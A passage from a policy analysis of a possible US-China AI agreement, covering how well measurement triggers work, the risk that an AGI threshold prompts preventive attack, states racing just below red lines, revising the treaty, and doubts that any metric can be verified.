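| Both, correlation 0.5 | 428 | 523 | 45% |
| Both, correlation 0.8 | 441 | 779 | 36% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second trigger removes fewer than half of the false alarms, whereas an independent one would remove nine-tenths. Loss and capability scores overlap. Ivanov found that about half of the recent progress in open-weight models would have continued with loss held constant, so the other half came with lower loss. Task horizons and the best-known capability index both rely heavily on programming tasks, so a model trained unusually heavily on code could set off both without being much use for anything else.

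Deliberate cheating makes the measures more likely to fail together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. If the state builds its best model in a hidden data centre, the compute count, the loss test and the task test all miss it. A second trigger helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first, as with a whistleblower's report and an electricity meter.

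The table also supports using different rules for different duties. Consultation places little burden on the parties, so the treaty can require it when either trigger is met, a rule that would miss very little. A pause is burdensome enough that the treaty should require it only when both triggers are met.

The two governments may also disagree about the 5%, even if they agree completely on how the trigger works. A more fearful government that thinks 20% of programmes are near the threshold will calculate that 69% of single alarms are true, and will want to act on an alarm that its rival regards as probably false.

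### Whether a trigger could bring on an attack

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why two rational states might fight even though both would do better to settle. One reason is that they may disagree about who is stronger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect AI to make such disagreements more likely, because nobody can count it as they count planes or missiles. A shared measure would help with this problem. Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a state about to become much stronger cannot convincingly promise not to use its strength later.

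Suppose two equally matched states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Each can expect 40 from fighting now, so both would prefer an even split. But if one state crosses the AGI threshold, it would have a 90% chance of winning a war. It could then expect 80 from fighting, so its rival would get at most 20 from any settlement. If the rival is sure this will happen, it is better off attacking now. A lasting even split would be better for both, but nothing would force the stronger state to keep to it.

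A measure can replace a permanent promise with a series of short ones, though it cannot make the permanent promise believable. If joint tests take place every three months, the rival has to believe only that the other state will not cross the threshold before the next test. If the probability of crossing is *p*, waiting is worth at most 50(1 − *p*) + 20*p*, which is more than 40 as long as *p* is below one third. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly suggests that making rivals more confident that they would not be trampled might be enough.

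The political scientist Sarah Kreps goes further in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the main danger is the long period before AGI arrives, when states can easily misjudge each other, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. On her view, knowing the margin calms states almost regardless of its size.

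That seems too hopeful when the margin is small. A rival that knows a run began on 100,000 H100s on March 1 can work out that it will pass 10²⁶ FLOP around March 30. If the rival does not expect the host to honour a pause, the last week of March is its final chance to attack. Uncertainty may strengthen the urge to attack, but according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, it may also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they cannot tell how large or close the danger is. A public count would remove that reason to hesitate. A state could hardly publish only reassuring results, since its rival would take silence for bad news.

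The state that is ahead could also be the attacker. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider whether AGI might tempt states into war to secure its advantages as well as to deny them to others. A count showing that the trailing state was about to catch up could alarm the leading state.

#### Racing to just below the line

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that an opponent can safely approach an explicit red line as long as it stops short. He was writing about threats of retaliation, but a trigger has the same weakness. With a consultation line at 350 hours, both states might build models with a horizon of 340 hours and store up better methods for later. If horizons double every four months, going from 340 to 350 hours takes about five days, so the states would lose the six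 months of warning that the line was supposed to provide.

Both states may be unwilling to stop there. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a mathematical model of the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, waiting keeps both sides alive, and they become less willing to strike first as the expected damage rises. In the model of the AGI race, the winner dominates the loser completely, and a state cannot make a global catastrophe less likely by waiting, so the expected damage from a catastrophe has no effect on when a state deploys its AI.

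This result assumes that AGI would allow total domination, which Fearon disputes in his contribution to the 2025 volume. He argues that even AGI could not reliably find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden weapon of a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. If he is right, the AGI threshold is further away than many people fear, and perhaps out of reach against another nuclear power. Mueller would reply that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of a first strike could still start a war.

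Negotiators can reduce these dangers without giving up the measure. A joint test could report only a broad range, and a series of thresholds at 90, 180 and 350 hours would make it harder for a state to sit unnoticed just below the last one. Mueller also thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as a state behaves well. A treaty might renew access to foreign chips after each satisfactory test. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* relies on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Renewable access would fit that approach better than MIRI's draft would, since the draft allows attacks on violators as a last resort.

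### Revising the agreement

The measures in such a treaty would go out of date much faster than its duties. The two states could agree to declare, consult and inspect for ten years, but let the compute limit, AI research test and task suite expire after twelve months. A joint technical committee would propose replacements. It could change a measure, but only the two governments could change the consequence attached to it.

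A committee with equal numbers from each side will sometimes deadlock, so the treaty needs a default. The best one is probably for the limits to tighten on schedule unless both states agree to hold them, because a state that wants more room then has a reason to negotiate. If the limits lapsed instead, a state that wanted to be free of them would only have to wait, and if they stayed the same, the compute limit would loosen in effect as algorithms improved. A state that wants more room could still leave the treaty, so the default cannot be much stricter than both states can tolerate.

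It isn't obvious who gains from delay. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* describes a hawkish view in Washington that drawn-out talks suit Beijing, which in some areas wants nothing to change. It adds that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after a DeepSeek release in September. A state that is catching up so fast would rather accept a freeze next year than this year. But on the much harder GDPx test, no Chinese model scored much above half the best American model's score. If Beijing trusts the first comparison and Washington the second, each may think it gains from delay.

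Neither country is ready to staff the committee. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that several agencies in the United States are competing for control of model evaluation, while China has many ministries with a stake in AI but no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Both countries need institutions that can define risk thresholds, evaluate models' abilities and speak for their governments.

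IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body with a coordinating group and technical subgroups that would include officials and industry representatives. The body would develop shared definitions, exchange information, set up procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterwards. It is modelled on the forum in which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. China cancelled that forum's talks in August 2022 in protest at an American politician's visit to Taiwan, so a treaty that depends on regular meetings could be disrupted by other political disputes.

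### What analysts have asked the US-China dialogue to define

The White House announced in September that the new dialogue would meet by November, Berkowitz reported. Two weeks earlier, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had made the most direct request for a trigger, asking the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would oblige them to slow development. They could start with a narrow definition and widen it later. A working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organizations would meet regularly and explore a Chinese suggestion of joint testing.

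The phrase came from Chinese state television, which said that any talks must distinguish a genuine security threat from mere technological competition. Borrowing it was good diplomacy, but the distinction doesn't fit the AGI threshold well. An AI that doubles the speed of AI research is a commercial product, and it is also what a rival has most reason to fear. China could classify it as competition and the United States as a threat, or the other way round, depending on who built it.

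Other proposals avoid the problem by naming particular dangers. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report that the industry analyst Paul Triolo wants red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state groups. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain American AI. Such red lines are easier to describe than closeness to AGI, but a state could respect all of Triolo's and still gain an irreversible lead.

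MacCarthy and Schonander think that both men expect too much. They propose that experts from the two governments compare how they test models and reduce risks, with neither side's actions depending on the other's. Red lines might come later, once the two sides trust each other more. At a Brookings event that China Daily covered in October, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the governments start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Such exchanges could produce common definitions, but they would do little to reassure a government that feared what its rival had not shown it.

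### Doubts that any metric can do the job

At the same event, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI. "The short answer is no," he said, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, recommends that the dialogue avoid verifiable metrics altogether. It argues that AI has no measure like battleship tonnage, which the naval powers limited in 1922, and that a research programme that keeps an agreement looks the same as one that breaks it. In its account, Japan left the naval treaties in 1934 and built freely, while its former partners had organized their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention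 in 1972 and secretly built one of the largest germ weapon programmes in history.

The naval limits and the biological weapons treaty are weak evidence about whether a metric can work. Negotiators could measure tonnage well enough, and the naval limits ended because Japan no longer wanted them. Japan had to give two years' notice, which at least warned the others. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections and no numbers to check. The two cases do show that a treaty needs a plan for a party's withdrawal. For AI, two years' notice would be of little use if a state could build a decisive model in six months.

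Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote for the 2025 volume, have a stronger argument. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about the host's other weapons, but an inspection deep enough to verify limits on an AI model would expose military and industrial secrets. This seems right for measurements of AI research but is less persuasive for compute, since inspectors can count chips and read electricity meters without seeing any code. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognizable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. That might calm fears about autonomous weapons, but an AI that designs its successors in a commercial laboratory would not be marked as military.

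Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. An agreement could still use such a scale for a trigger, which needs only a ranking, but not for a limit on the speed of progress, because "twice as fast" means nothing unless the units are equal. Saying that a rival is halfway to the AGI threshold, the kind of figure a worried government would most want, also requires equal units.
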